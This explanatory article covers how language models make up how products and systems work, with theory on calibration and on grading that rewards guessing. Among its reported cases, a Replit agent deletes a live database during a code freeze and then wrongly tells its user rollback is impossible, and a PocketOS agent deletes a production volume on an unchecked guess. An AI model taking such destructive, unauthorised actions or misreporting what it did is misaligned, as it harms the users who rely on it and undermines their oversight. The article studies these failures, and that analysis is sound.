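# When Language Models Make Up How a Specific Product or System Works

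## What it means for a model to make up how a product works

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. People often ask chatbots built on these models how a particular appliance, software library or machine works. Sometimes the training text contained the answer, but often it contained a lot about similar products and very little about that one. In that case, the model tends to describe how similar products usually work and present the description as fact about the product in question.

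Suppose that shops sell a fictional dehumidifier called the Torvik 300, and that no model's training text included its manual. A user asks a chatbot how the machine determines when to defrost. The chatbot replies, "The coil of the Torvik 300 can ice over in a cool room. A temperature sensor on the coil detects this. When the coil has been below −1 °C for ten minutes, the unit starts a defrost cycle."

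The chatbot's first sentence rests on general knowledge. A dehumidifier passes damp air over a cold coil so that water condenses there, and a coil that runs near freezing will sometimes collect frost. According to Frigidaire's *Dehumidifier*, a support page for owners, this happens even in normal operation. The second sentence is an inference from the product class, because other dehumidifiers, including Frigidaire's, have a sensor on the coil, so this one probably does too. The third sentence has no support. Ten minutes and −1 °C are plausible numbers for such a rule, and Pioneer's *Understand the Defrost Function* gives similar ones for one ducted model, a coil at or below −1 °C for at least 15 minutes. All three sentences have the same tone, so the reader cannot tell that each has less support than the one before.

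A *mechanism claim* is a statement about how a named product or system does something, including its parts, steps, settings or causes. All three sentences are mechanism claims. A *confabulated mechanism* is a mechanism claim that a model has based on what is typical of similar things but stated as specific fact, with no intent to deceive. The ten-minute rule is a clear example. The sensor is another, though it is much more likely to be true.

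A model's *parametric knowledge* is what it can state from its training alone, without documents or search. The term comes from the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A chatbot that looked up the manual could also draw on that text, so *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) treats the two set-ups separately.

Minor appliances are in the *long tail*, the many subjects that appear rarely in training data. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal and colleagues counted the training documents that mentioned the things a question was about. Accuracy rose with the count, and they found evidence that the link was causal. Newer models can store a rare fact and still fail to recall it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150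 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to that point, and as recalled if the model could answer differently worded questions about it. The strongest models had stored 95–98% of the facts. For Gemini 3 Pro, the gap between the most and least visited pages was 5 percentage points in storage and about 21 in recall. But far less text exists about the defrost threshold of an obscure dehumidifier than about most things with a Wikipedia page, so for products, much of the problem is probably still that the model never stored the fact.

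Checking an answer like the chatbot's starts with splitting it into *atomic claims*, statements that a reader can check individually. The idea comes from Min and colleagues (2023), who proposed the "atomic fact", a short sentence with one piece of information. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) points out that splitting too finely loses conditions. It keeps a core statement, attaches its conditions as qualifiers, and counts the core and each qualifier separately. The ten-minute rule then has a core (the unit starts a defrost cycle) and two qualifiers, a temperature and a duration. If the Torvik worked like the Pioneer machine, two of these three parts would be right, but marking the sentence as a whole would give it zero. A careless split would leave "the unit waits ten minutes", which can't be checked without the condition that starts the wait.

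### Why a mechanism is not like a name or a date

Guessing a name seldom works. Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* gives the example of a student who does not know who negotiated the purchase of southern Arizona from Mexico. If the student guessed "John Smith", the most common name in the United States, the guess would be right about once in 10,000 tries by the essay's estimate.

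A mechanism is different because one can piece it together from general principles. Anyone who knows that cold coils collect frost and that temperature sensors are cheap can work out most of a defrost system without having seen one. Engineers who face the same problem also tend to reach similar solutions, so the result is often right.

The chatbot's sentence about the sensor is not true of every dehumidifier. A Kenmore owner's manual covers some models with a sensor that shuts off the compressor when ice builds up, and others with no such control, which owners have to unplug until the ice melts. The chatbot's sentence would be true of the first group and false of the second. For the second group, the user's question also has a false *presupposition* (something a question takes for granted), because it assumes that the machine defrosts itself. Haier describes its automatic defrost as depending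 on the room's temperature (below 60 °F, or about 16 °C), not the coil's.

A wrong mechanism is also hard to spot. In *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, Marín (2026) had a non-expert answer questions from memory and paired 212 of the resulting wrong answers with verified ones. On technical questions, the person kept the form of a proper explanation but filled in the wrong details. For example, the person described GROUP BY, a database command that gathers rows with the same value, as a way of dividing a query among several machines. Marín argues that software that compares the wording of answers will hardly detect such a swap, since the right answer has the same vocabulary and sentence shape. One person, not a language model, wrote all the wrong answers, so this is more an illustration of the problem than a measurement of it. The dehumidifier example shows the same difficulty,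 because "ten minutes" and "fifteen minutes" make equally good sentences, and a reader would have to check the manual or test the machine to choose between them. NIST, the US standards agency, likewise warns in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) that false content is a particular concern in long open-ended answers and in subjects that demand expertise.

The inference itself is not a fault. A repair technician who had never opened a Torvik would also reason that most of these machines have a sensor on the coil, and could usefully suggest looking there first. *Abstention*, which means declining to answer or admitting ignorance, would have been better for the ten-minute rule, but abstaining from the whole answer would have deprived the user of two sentences that are probably true.

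What the answer lacks is a *source label*, a mark that shows whether the model recalled a claim, read it in a supplied document, inferred it from similar cases or guessed it. (Training and grading tend to reward a plausible guess, which goes some way to explain why models leave the label out.)

### "Hallucination" and "confabulation"

The usual word for false output from a language model is "hallucination". *Hallucination or Confabulation?* (Smith, Greaves and Panch, 2023) objects that a hallucination is a sensory experience without a stimulus, and that a language model has no sensory experiences. It proposes "confabulation", a psychiatric term for made-up detail that the speaker does not recognise as made up. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues, 2026) agrees about language models but keeps "hallucination" for speech-recognition software, which takes in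 sound and sometimes transcribes words that nobody spoke. NIST uses "confabulation" as its name for the risk.

*Stranger than Fiction* (Bortolotti, 2017) describes the clinical case of Henry, whose memory is impaired after frontal brain damage. He has been married for 30 years, but when asked how long, he says four months. When asked how he then has four children, he says he adopted them. Henry is filling the gaps in his memory with something plausible given what he does know, rather than lying.

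The definitions Bortolotti prefers treat the fault in confabulation as poor grounding rather than falsehood. A person with no access to the evidence may still say something true by accident. The same applies to claims about products, so the chatbot's sentence about the sensor can be correct and still be confabulated.

Sui, Duede and colleagues note in *Confabulation* (2024) that researchers often use "confabulation" as a mere synonym for "hallucination". A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suspected that the term was a rebranding that makes errors sound innocent.

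A more serious difficulty is that researchers have given "confabulation" conflicting technical meanings. Farquhar and colleagues, in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use it only for wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Their example is a drug question that a model gets right on some tries and wrong on others. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use it only for confident errors that persist however the question is worded, which would exclude the drug question. If a model gave a Torvik threshold of ten minutes on every try, Kim and colleagues could count that as a confabulation, but Farquhar and colleagues would consider it too stable. The definition of a confabulated mechanism given above depends on how the model arrived at the claim, so it can apply whether or not the answer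 changes between tries.

Researchers are also inconsistent about whether an openly uncertain error counts as a hallucination. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% define it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought that researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only 4 reported having done so in their own work. Yona and colleagues also favor the separation, and would call an error with a suitable hedge a hypothesis rather than a hallucination. If the chatbot had written that the delay was probably around ten minutes, but that this was a guess, a test that treats all errors alike would still have marked the answer as a hallucination.

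### Where a claim comes from, and how sure the model is

Philosophers of memory distinguish whether a person retained some information from whether the resulting memory is accurate. Michaelian (2016), in *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning*, sets out the four combinations and argues that they must allow for "veridical confabulation", a made-up memory that happens to be true. Similar combinations apply to the dehumidifier example.

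| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Recalled** | The training text contained the Torvik's manual, and the model repeats the defrost rule from it. | The training text contained a forum post with the wrong rule, and the model repeats that. |
| **Inferred** | The model infers a coil sensor from similar machines, and the Torvik has one. | The model makes the same inference, and the Torvik has no sensor. |

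Repeating the forum post is an ordinary error. A model that repeats bad training data is misinformed, as de Boer and colleagues put it, and has not confabulated. Both cells in the bottom row are confabulated mechanisms if the model states its inference as fact. Bernecker (2017) makes the same distinction for people in *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, where a confabulated memory lacks the right causal history, whether or not it is true.

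Michaelian thinks the reliability of the process matters, not whether it drew on retained information. Both views have some merit for someone with an iced-up dehumidifier. The claims about the sensor and the ten-minute delay have equally little to do with any text about the Torvik, but the sensor claim comes from a fairly dependable pattern and the delay claim does not. This is a reason for a source label to distinguish "inferred from similar cases" from "guessed".

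*Confidence* is how likely a claim is to be true, according to the model's words or scores. It can be high or low in any of the four cells. If fifty websites had copied the wrong forum post, a model might well repeat it with great confidence. It could be just as confident, and right, in inferring that a coil below freezing in damp air will collect frost, even with no text about the Torvik to go on. The user should check whether the original text was correct if the claim was recalled, and whether this machine is an exception if it was inferred.

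A model's stated confidence can be judged in two ways. *Calibration* is how closely the confidence matches the share of claims that prove true. *Discrimination* is how well it separates true claims from false ones. Yona and colleagues show the difference with a model that attaches 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. If it makes 100 claims about a product's mechanism, 60 are true, so its calibration is perfect. But it has no discrimination, because it gives true and false claims the same confidence.

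Suppose a second model makes 100 claims. It assigns 90% confidence to 50 of them, of which 45 are true, and 30% to the other 50, of which 15 are true. Like the first model, it is right 60 times in 100 and perfectly calibrated, but the user can use its confidence levels to decide which claims to check first. How well confidence separates true claims from false ones is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true claim has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. The first model scores 0.5, which is chance, and the second scores about 0.81. A perfect score is 1.0.

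Published AUROC values for factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85, according to Yona and colleagues, so the confidence scores of correct and incorrect answers still overlap a lot. In their simulation of a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% by abstaining meant withholding 52% of the correct answers.

Their own proposal is *faithful uncertainty*, wording whose doubt matches the model's internal uncertainty about that claim. "I am uncertain" would then mean that the model is likely to give a conflicting answer if asked again. Users would see this doubt if the model gave the Torvik's threshold as ten minutes on one try and twenty on the next, but not if it answered ten every time because ten is typical for such machines. They could still learn from a source label that the number did not come from information about the Torvik.

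## Reported cases from products in use

The Torvik is fictional, but chatbots have made similar mistakes about real products. Four cases from 2025 are easier to check than most because people involved wrote about them publicly at the time.

### A feature and a rule that were not there

Soundslice is a website whose scanner turns photographs of sheet music into notation that people can play back and edit. *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists* (Holovaty, 2025) describes how the scanner's error logs began to fill with screenshots of ChatGPT conversations that users had uploaded. The screenshots contained ASCII tablature, which is guitar music written in plain text, with a row of dashes for each string and numbers for the frets. The scanner could not read it. Adrian Holovaty, one of the site's developers, puzzled over the uploads for weeks, until he tried ChatGPT himself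 and found that it was telling people to create a Soundslice account and import the tablature there to hear it played.

Soundslice had never had or advertised a feature for importing ASCII tablature, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Hallucinated a Feature, Forcing Human Developers to Add It*. The company considered posting disclaimers but built the importer instead, although it had been near the bottom of Holovaty's list for the year. He was happy to give people a useful tool but felt that the company had been forced to build it.

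The importer made ChatGPT's advice correct, although the model had no better grounds for it than before.

In April 2025, Cursor, an AI coding assistant, kept logging out customers who switched between computers, and the company's own support desk gave them a wrong explanation. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, reports that customers who asked about the logouts got an email from "Sam" saying they were expected under a new login policy. eWeek quotes the email, which said that Cursor worked with one device per subscription as "a core security feature".

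Sam was a chatbot, and there was no new policy. Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, wrote on Reddit that the bot had given an incorrect response and that the company was investigating a bug. By then, some users had reportedly cancelled their subscriptions.

Posts on Cursor's forum slightly complicate the case. In the thread *Auto logout frequently*, someone writing for the company agreed that customers could use Cursor on only one machine at a time, but blamed the logouts on unintended side effects of recent changes. One user traced the logouts to particular versions of the program, in which a single login opened more than ten sessions and made earlier ones expire. In another thread, *Can a Cursor subscription be used on two devices simultaneously*, someone warned that the system might treat simultaneous use as abuse and log out one of the devices.

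There was apparently some limit, but the bot misstated it as one device per subscription rather than one at a time, and it also gave the wrong cause for the logouts. If the bot had access to replies like these, it may have misreported a real text rather than made up a policy based on what other companies do. The public record does not show which happened.

### Models describing the systems they run in

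Two cases from the summer of 2025 suggest that a model is no more reliable about the product it is part of than about other products.

Replit is a service for building software with an *agent*, a program in which a language model runs commands as well as writing text. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was testing it in July. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database during a "code freeze", a period in which it was supposed to change nothing. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

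Replit has a rollback function, which returns a project to an earlier saved state. In posts that LatestLY (2025) reproduces, Lemkin wrote that the agent had told him a rollback was impossible in this case and that it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked.

The correct answer was in Replit's quick-start guide, which The Stack (2025) quotes as listing "any database changes" among the things a rollback reverses. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, also described the backups as a one-click restore. The Stack is rather scornful of Lemkin for not reading the manual, and notes that he did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. It is therefore hard to say whether the agent had the guide available and did not use it, or never had it.

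The agent used Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, models trained by Anthropic rather than Replit. The models could have learned about Replit's rollback from training text or the guide, or the agent could have tried the function, but running inside Replit did not by itself give them this information. After the incident, Replit began to separate development databases from the ones customers use. Its current documentation describes how to restore the development database together with the code, so a model that had learned the older arrangement could easily give outdated advice.

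Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that answers questions on Musk's social network, X. X briefly suspended Grok's account on August 11, 2025, and when it came back, users asked what had happened. Grok told some of them that X had suspended it for stating that Israel and the United States were committing genocide in Gaza. It also mentioned technical bugs, the platform's rules on hateful conduct, and wrong answers that users had reported, according to RTHK's *AI chatbot Grok left smarting by Gaza 'genocide' row* (2025). BOOM found that in a French post, Grok attributed the suspension to its quoting of statistics on homicide and race, while in a Portuguese one it suggested bugs or mass reports.

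Musk called the suspension "just a dumb error" and said that Grok did not know the reason for it. X never gave a full explanation. It referred vaguely to "inappropriate posts" (Gizmodo, 2025), which fits some of Grok's explanations better than Musk's, so one of Grok's may have been at least partly right. But Grok presented several different causes as the cause, and it could not have had good grounds for all of them. In a much better reply, which NDTV (2025) reproduces, Grok wrote that official details were unclear.

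In this case the chatbot and the platform had the same owner, but this made no obvious difference. Without the moderation records or a tool for looking them up, a chatbot is in much the same position as an outsider trying to explain why X suspended an account.

The same caution applies when an agent explains its own mistakes. Replit's agent explained a deletion by writing that it had panicked when database queries came back empty. The explanation is familiar, since a human programmer might well panic and delete something, but it is weak evidence that anything like panic caused the deletion.

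### Why the claims were easy to believe

Each of these claims would be unremarkable if made about some other system of the same kind. A site that plays sheet music could reasonably accept guitar tablature, and Soundslice now does. Subscription services do log people out to stop them sharing accounts. AMBOSS, a medical study service, says in its *Account Sharing Update* that it may have logged users out of some devices for this reason. Deleted data often cannot be recovered. Vanlightly discusses the Replit case in *Remediation* and notes that deleting a live server may be irreversible if nobody has made a backup. Social networks suspend accounts for hateful posts, and they also suspend accounts by mistake.

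The Soundslice case follows the same pattern as the dehumidifier's defrost rule, but it is more about whether a feature existed than about how a mechanism worked.

The cases differ in how easily users could discover the truth. Anyone who followed ChatGPT's advice about Soundslice would soon see the upload fail. Cursor's customers had a harder time, because the logouts they had noticed seemed to confirm the rule. In Lemkin's case, the false claim discouraged him from trying to restore his data, the one test that would have exposed it. If he had believed the agent completely, he might have given up on data he could have restored in a few minutes. He told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's account.

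The problem has continued with newer models. freeCodeCamp (2026) describes a support chatbot at an unnamed software company in April 2026, running on Claude Opus 4.6. The company had released a new feature but forgotten to add it to the database the chatbot used for its answers. When a customer asked how to use the feature, the chatbot replied that it did not exist. The customer objected that they were paying for it, and the chatbot told them the company was ripping them off.

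This anecdote is second-hand, but it is a useful counterpart to the Soundslice case. The chatbot inferred that the product lacked a feature because the chatbot's documents didn't mention it. That inference is often sensible, and it would have been helpful here if the reply had said that the feature was missing from the documents and might be new. The accusation against the company was a further guess based on the first.

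freeCodeCamp also recounts an accident at PocketOS, a maker of car-rental software, in the same month. Jer Crane, who runs the company, had given a coding agent a routine task in a test copy of the system. The agent ran into a problem with a login credential and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. According to the article, which draws on Crane's own post-mortem, it guessed that the deletion would affect only the test copy and did not check. The deletion destroyed the live database, along with the backups that the hosting company, Railway, kept in the same volume. Railway's chief executive later restored the data by hand from internal copies.

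The Replit agent's claim had little wrong with it as a general statement about databases. If an agent had told Crane that he could not undo the deletion himself, it would have been about right. The PocketOS agent also wrongly assumed something about how a particular system worked, but it acted on the assumption instead of stating it to Crane. A source label on the agent's answers would not have helped, because the database was gone before there was an answer to label. To prevent the deletion, the agent would have had to notice that it was guessing before it ran the command.

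### A study of shopping questions

In September 2026, the startup Product.ai published a study of 220 shopping questions on subjects such as laptops, mattresses and robotic vacuum cleaners. The News International's *Can you trust AI chatbots with your holiday shopping?* (2026) reports that the company put each question five times to the free and paid versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity and got 8,794 answers. The company counted a conflict wherever answers contradicted each other on an easily checked detail. It found a repeatable conflict for 86% of the questions, including 97% of those that directly compared two products and 75% of simple factual ones.

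Product.ai's business is checking product claims against evidence, so it stands to gain if shoppers distrust chatbots. That is no reason to dismiss its numbers, but the headline figure sounds worse than it is, because a question counts as a conflict if even one of the eight chatbot versions consistently gives a different answer. If each version were consistently wrong on 22% of the questions and consistently right on the other 78%, and their errors were independent, at least one of the eight would be wrong on about 86% of the questions (1 − 0.78⁸ ≈ 0.86).

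Two chatbots can also disagree without either making anything up. They may have found different sellers, or one may have read an old web page. Prices are especially likely to go out of date. Of 913 price answers that Product.ai could verify, 85% matched the current listed price, and the wrong ones were off by a median of $300. These figures don't show how many of the wrong prices a model had made up.

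The measure could also miss many confabulated mechanisms. If a vacuum cleaner lacks a sensor that most others have, every chatbot might infer that it has one, and they would all agree on the wrong answer. Product.ai's head of search product recommends comparing several chatbots or visiting the manufacturer's website. The website is the better check for such errors, because models trained on similar text are likely to make similar guesses.

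The study also measured "costly errors", a term that the news report does not define. The rate ranged from 14% for the paid version of Perplexity to 56% for the free version of Gemini. Claude's rate was much lower in the paid version than in the free one (21% against 44%), while Gemini's was almost the same in both (54% against 56%). The rate evidently depends a lot on the service, which is one more reason not to read the 86% as an error rate for chatbots in general.

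### Who answers for the chatbot

A company may have to pay when its chatbot misdescribes its terms. The standard example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia decided in February 2024. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) recounts that Jake Moffatt consulted the airline's chatbot after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could buy a full-fare ticket, then claim a bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline had no such policy and refused the claim. It argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission", rejected it and ordered Air Canada to pay.

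The tribunal deals with small claims and its decisions do not bind other courts, so the case is better evidence of how one adjudicator reasoned than of settled law. The reasoning would fairly easily apply to Cursor, whose support bot also answered customers in the company's name. It would not obviously apply to Soundslice, where the chatbot belonged to someone else. Soundslice had not promised anyone a tablature importer, but it still had to decide what to do about users who were disappointed not to find one.

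### How much the cases can establish

In the reported cases, chatbots and agents gave confident, false accounts of real products to people who depended on them. The consequences included cancelled subscriptions at Cursor and unplanned programming work at Soundslice.

Reported cases cannot show how often chatbots make up how a product works. Holovaty noticed the problem because he happened to read a log of the failed uploads, and he had no way to count the people who asked ChatGPT about Soundslice and got a correct answer. Reporters also have little reason to write about a chatbot that guesses correctly. A wrong defrost time for a dehumidifier may go unnoticed, since the owner will probably just wait for the ice to melt. Missing the correct answers makes chatbots look worse than they are, while missing the unnoticed errors makes them look better, and there is no good way to tell from news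 reports which effect is larger. Measuring the rate requires asking a model a fixed set of questions with known answers and counting both its right and wrong answers.

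## Why training and grading favour a plausible guess

Developers build a chatbot in two stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict text. In *post-training*, developers adjust the model to answer questions helpfully, and they compare versions by their scores on standard tests, called *benchmarks*. Theorists have argued that both stages encourage a model to guess when it lacks a fact. They had facts like birthdays in mind, so it isn't obvious how much of the theory applies to questions about how a product or system works.

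### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a model that imitates text well will produce falsehoods even if its training text contains none. One of their examples is a sentence about what someone ate for lunch, where and why. Such a fact is *arbitrary*, meaning that nothing else in the training text reveals whether it is true.

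Suppose that a model trains on a million posts that each report one lunch, and that half of the posts report a lunch that no other post mentions. By a standard statistical estimate, the share of facts seen exactly once is roughly the chance that the next post will report something new. So about half of all further posts would describe unfamiliar lunches, and a model that imitates the posts accurately must do the same. But it can't tell which unfamiliar lunches really happened. Far more lunches could have happened than did, so nearly all of the ones it describes will be false. The result has this form:

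hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small terms

Miscalibration here is the difference between how likely the model is to produce various statements and how often such statements occur in real text, not how confident the model sounds. A model that only repeated lunches from its training posts would make no errors, but it would be badly miscalibrated, because new lunches keep appearing in real posts.

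Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the proof to models that answer questions and to training text that sometimes includes "I don't know". They expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong if 20% of the birthdays in its training text appear only once. Country capitals appear many times, so this bound gives no reason to expect errors about them.

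In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship between false output and the share of facts seen only once in training. They trained very simple models, which choose each item based on the one before it, on 10,000 samples of facts about films. As the share of facts seen once went from 0% to 100%, the share of false output rose from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, which is consistent with false output rising more slowly than the share of facts seen once. They also made models miscalibrated on purpose by repeating some of the training examples, as few as 5%. This cut false output by up to 40%, and it also reduced false output in most of their tests on larger language models.

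### How well this fits mechanisms

Kalai and Vempala's original proof assumes, mainly for simplicity, that each document contains at most one fact and that all the facts are true. They say that several facts per document might reduce errors. The proof also assumes that false claims far outnumber true ones and that no unseen claim is much more likely to be true than the rest. These two assumptions matter more for claims about how a product or system works.

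The version of the bound for questions is weaker when there are few possible answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, subtract from the bound 2 divided by the number of wrong answers. A birthday has 364 wrong answers, so they subtract about half a percentage point. If a dehumidifier could defrost in response to a sensor on the coil, in response to the room's temperature, on a timer, or not at all, there would be only three wrong answers, and the subtraction would be 67 percentage points. The bound would then be above zero only if more than two-thirds of the facts appeared only once.

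Designers also don't choose among the four at random. Kalai and Vempala note that a model might make fewer errors about "predictable eaters", who have similar lunches every day, because it could learn their habits. Engineers' design choices are fairly predictable too. The proof exempts facts that follow entirely from rules, such as 572 < 120,523. Kalai and Vempala concede that their assumptions may fail for facts with even a mild systematic component, and most mechanisms have a stronger one.

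The theory therefore fits some parts of the chatbot's answer about the Torvik better than others. Anyone who knows the physics can work out that a cold coil collects frost. The ten-minute delay is more arbitrary, like a birthday, because the designer could have chosen eight minutes or twenty, although round numbers are more likely. The sensor is somewhere in between. So a pretrained model will probably make more errors about settings and thresholds than about overall design.

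Models make up arbitrary facts partly because some facts appear only once in the training data, but this does not explain every case. Kalai and Vempala point out that most publications appear in several places online, yet models have often invented titles. Kalai and Vempala suggest that the models may have lacked the capacity to store all the real titles.

### How training loses rare details

A model may not learn the contents of a manual even if the manual is in its training text. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, survey the ways a model can lose rare facts.

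Training repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters to make the actual next word more likely. A fact that appears once causes few adjustments, and later adjustments from common text can overwrite them. The model can often reduce its prediction error by learning a general pattern instead of the individual fact. Badhe and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to predict that someone born in 18th-century France was a peasant. The equivalent for appliances would be to predict a coil sensor whenever a text mentions defrosting.

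Rare facts also share limited space inside the model, which represents more features than it has dimensions to keep them apart. The resulting interference mostly affects the rare features. Unusual names cause another problem because the software that prepares text for the model splits them into fragments. For example, "Torvik" might become two or three pieces that also occur in unrelated words.

A model can fail to state even a fact it has stored. Chatbots commonly discard the least likely next words before choosing one, and the correct word for a rare fact may be among those discarded.

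The survey does not show how much each of these factors contributes, and the balance is probably different for an obscure dehumidifier than for the Wikipedia subjects that Calderon and colleagues tested.

### Why guessing earns more than "I don't know"

Post-training could teach a model to admit when it doesn't know something. Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks discourage this, because most give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining. They compare the model to a student taking an exam with no penalty for wrong answers.

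"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to mark answers to real users' requests out of 10. Under its instructions, "I don't know" could get a 3 or 4, while a fair answer with factual errors gets a 5 or 6.

Two of OpenAI's models show the effect on a test of 4,326 short factual questions. According to Kalai and colleagues, o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and almost never abstained. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini scores higher on accuracy, although it made more than three times as many errors.

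When the researchers told GPT-5-mini to guess, its accuracy rose to 21.8% and its error rate to 76.7%, which means only about 9% of the extra answers were right. A guess about how a product works would often have a much better chance of being right, so a model has even more to gain from guessing on those questions.

Kalai and colleagues propose penalising errors and stating the penalty in the question. The question includes an instruction to answer only if the model's confidence is above a threshold *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points.

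The formula comes from a short calculation. If the penalty is *L* and the chance of being right is *p*, the expected score of an answer is *p* − (1 − *p*)*L*. This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). Setting that expression equal to *t* gives *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*). A threshold of 0.75 therefore needs a penalty of 3. (The 2025 paper prints 2 at one point, but its own formula gives 3.)

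Suppose a model is 60% confident that the Torvik's fan keeps running during a defrost. Under the usual rule, the claim has an expected score of 0.6, so the model should make it. With a penalty of 3, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. The table adds three claims from the chatbot's answer, with illustrative confidence levels.

| Claim | Confidence | No penalty | Penalty 1 (*t* = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (*t* = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (*t* = 0.9) |
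|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The coil can ice over in a cool room | 95% | +0.95 | +0.90 | +0.80 | +0.50 |
| A sensor on the coil detects the ice | 80% | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.20 | −1.00 |
| The fan runs during a defrost | 60% | +0.60 | +0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| The delay is ten minutes | 10% | +0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 | −8.00 |

Even the smallest penalty would discourage the model from inventing the delay. But the claim about the sensor still has a positive score at a penalty of 3, even though the model has no information about this particular machine.

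### The usual design and the unusual product

Suppose that 80% of dehumidifiers use a coil sensor and 20% go by the room's temperature, and that a model has learned these proportions but not which machines use which method. If it named the sensor in 80% of its answers, to match the proportions, it would be right 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If it named the sensor every time, it would be right 80% of the time. Grading by accuracy therefore favours giving every owner the more common answer.

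This is worse for people with unusual machines, who used to get the right answer one time in five and now never get it. Asking again no longer helps, because the model now gives the same answer every time.

Owners of unusual machines may also be more likely to ask. Someone whose machine behaves like every other dehumidifier has little reason to ask a chatbot how it defrosts. If owners of unusual machines were four times as likely to ask, they would send half of the questions, and the standard answer would be right only 50% of the time. With a penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer, the expected score at 80% confidence would be +0.2 points per answer, but the actual average would be −1. The model's 80% confidence would be accurate for dehumidifiers in general but far too high for the questions it receives.

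Errors also add up in a long explanation. If an answer makes ten independent claims, each 80% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is about 11% (0.8¹⁰). Real claims about one machine are seldom independent. If all ten depended on whether the machine had a coil sensor, they would all be true 80% of the time and all false otherwise. On average, eight of the ten claims are true in both cases, but in the second case the explanation is much more likely to be entirely right or entirely wrong.

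The effect of a penalty depends on how the grader divides the answer. If the penalty is 3 and the ten claims are independent, marking each claim separately gives an expected total of +2.0 points. Marking the explanation as a whole, so that one false claim makes it wrong, gives about −2.6. Kalai and colleagues mark answers as a whole in their theory, but acknowledge that it would be natural to count degrees of error in longer answers.

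### Would different grading be enough?

A stated threshold helps only if a model can distinguish its stronger claims from its weaker ones, and current models do this imperfectly. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues gave the factual test to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with the grading rule stated in each question. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four still scored below zero, worse than if they had answered "I don't know" to every question.

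The results were more encouraging for a simple safeguard, where the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Without a stated rule, the safeguard lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, which would discourage developers from using it. With a stated penalty of 1, it raised the model's average score from 0.46 to 0.55. The other three models showed the same pattern. This is decent evidence that the proposed grading would reward developers for reducing errors. The safeguard would be less effective against made-up mechanisms, since a model that infers the same typical design both times would pass.

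Under some conditions, using a penalty as a training reward can also push a model towards refusing everything, as Che, Yuan and colleagues show in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026). The average reward rises towards zero as this happens, so the training curve looks like an improvement. Within ten training steps, models in their experiments stopped answering questions they could still solve. Other experiments have gone better. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), the model Qwen3-8B learned to abstain on 55.2% of questions in a test of rare facts and lost less than 15% of its accuracy in relative terms.

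It is also unclear how much of the problem comes from grading. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and the incentive to guess as causes, but do not separate their effects empirically. Developers use benchmark scores to choose data and methods, so the incentive is plausible. But a model might also describe the Torvik confidently because manuals and product pages are written confidently, regardless of what benchmarks reward.

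Human raters may also push models towards plausible guesses. In a common form of post-training, people compare answers, and a second program called a *reward model* learns to predict their preferences. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, argue that reward models inherit the raters' preference for confident, fluent answers over hedged ones. If so, answers about products seem especially likely to be affected, because few raters will have the manual to check them against, and "after ten minutes" looks more informative than "after a while". But Badhe and colleagues describe studies in which this kind of training makes models hedge or refuse too often on obscure subjects. The direction of the effect probably depends on the raters' instructions, and a benchmark penalty would not correct a bias in their judgements.

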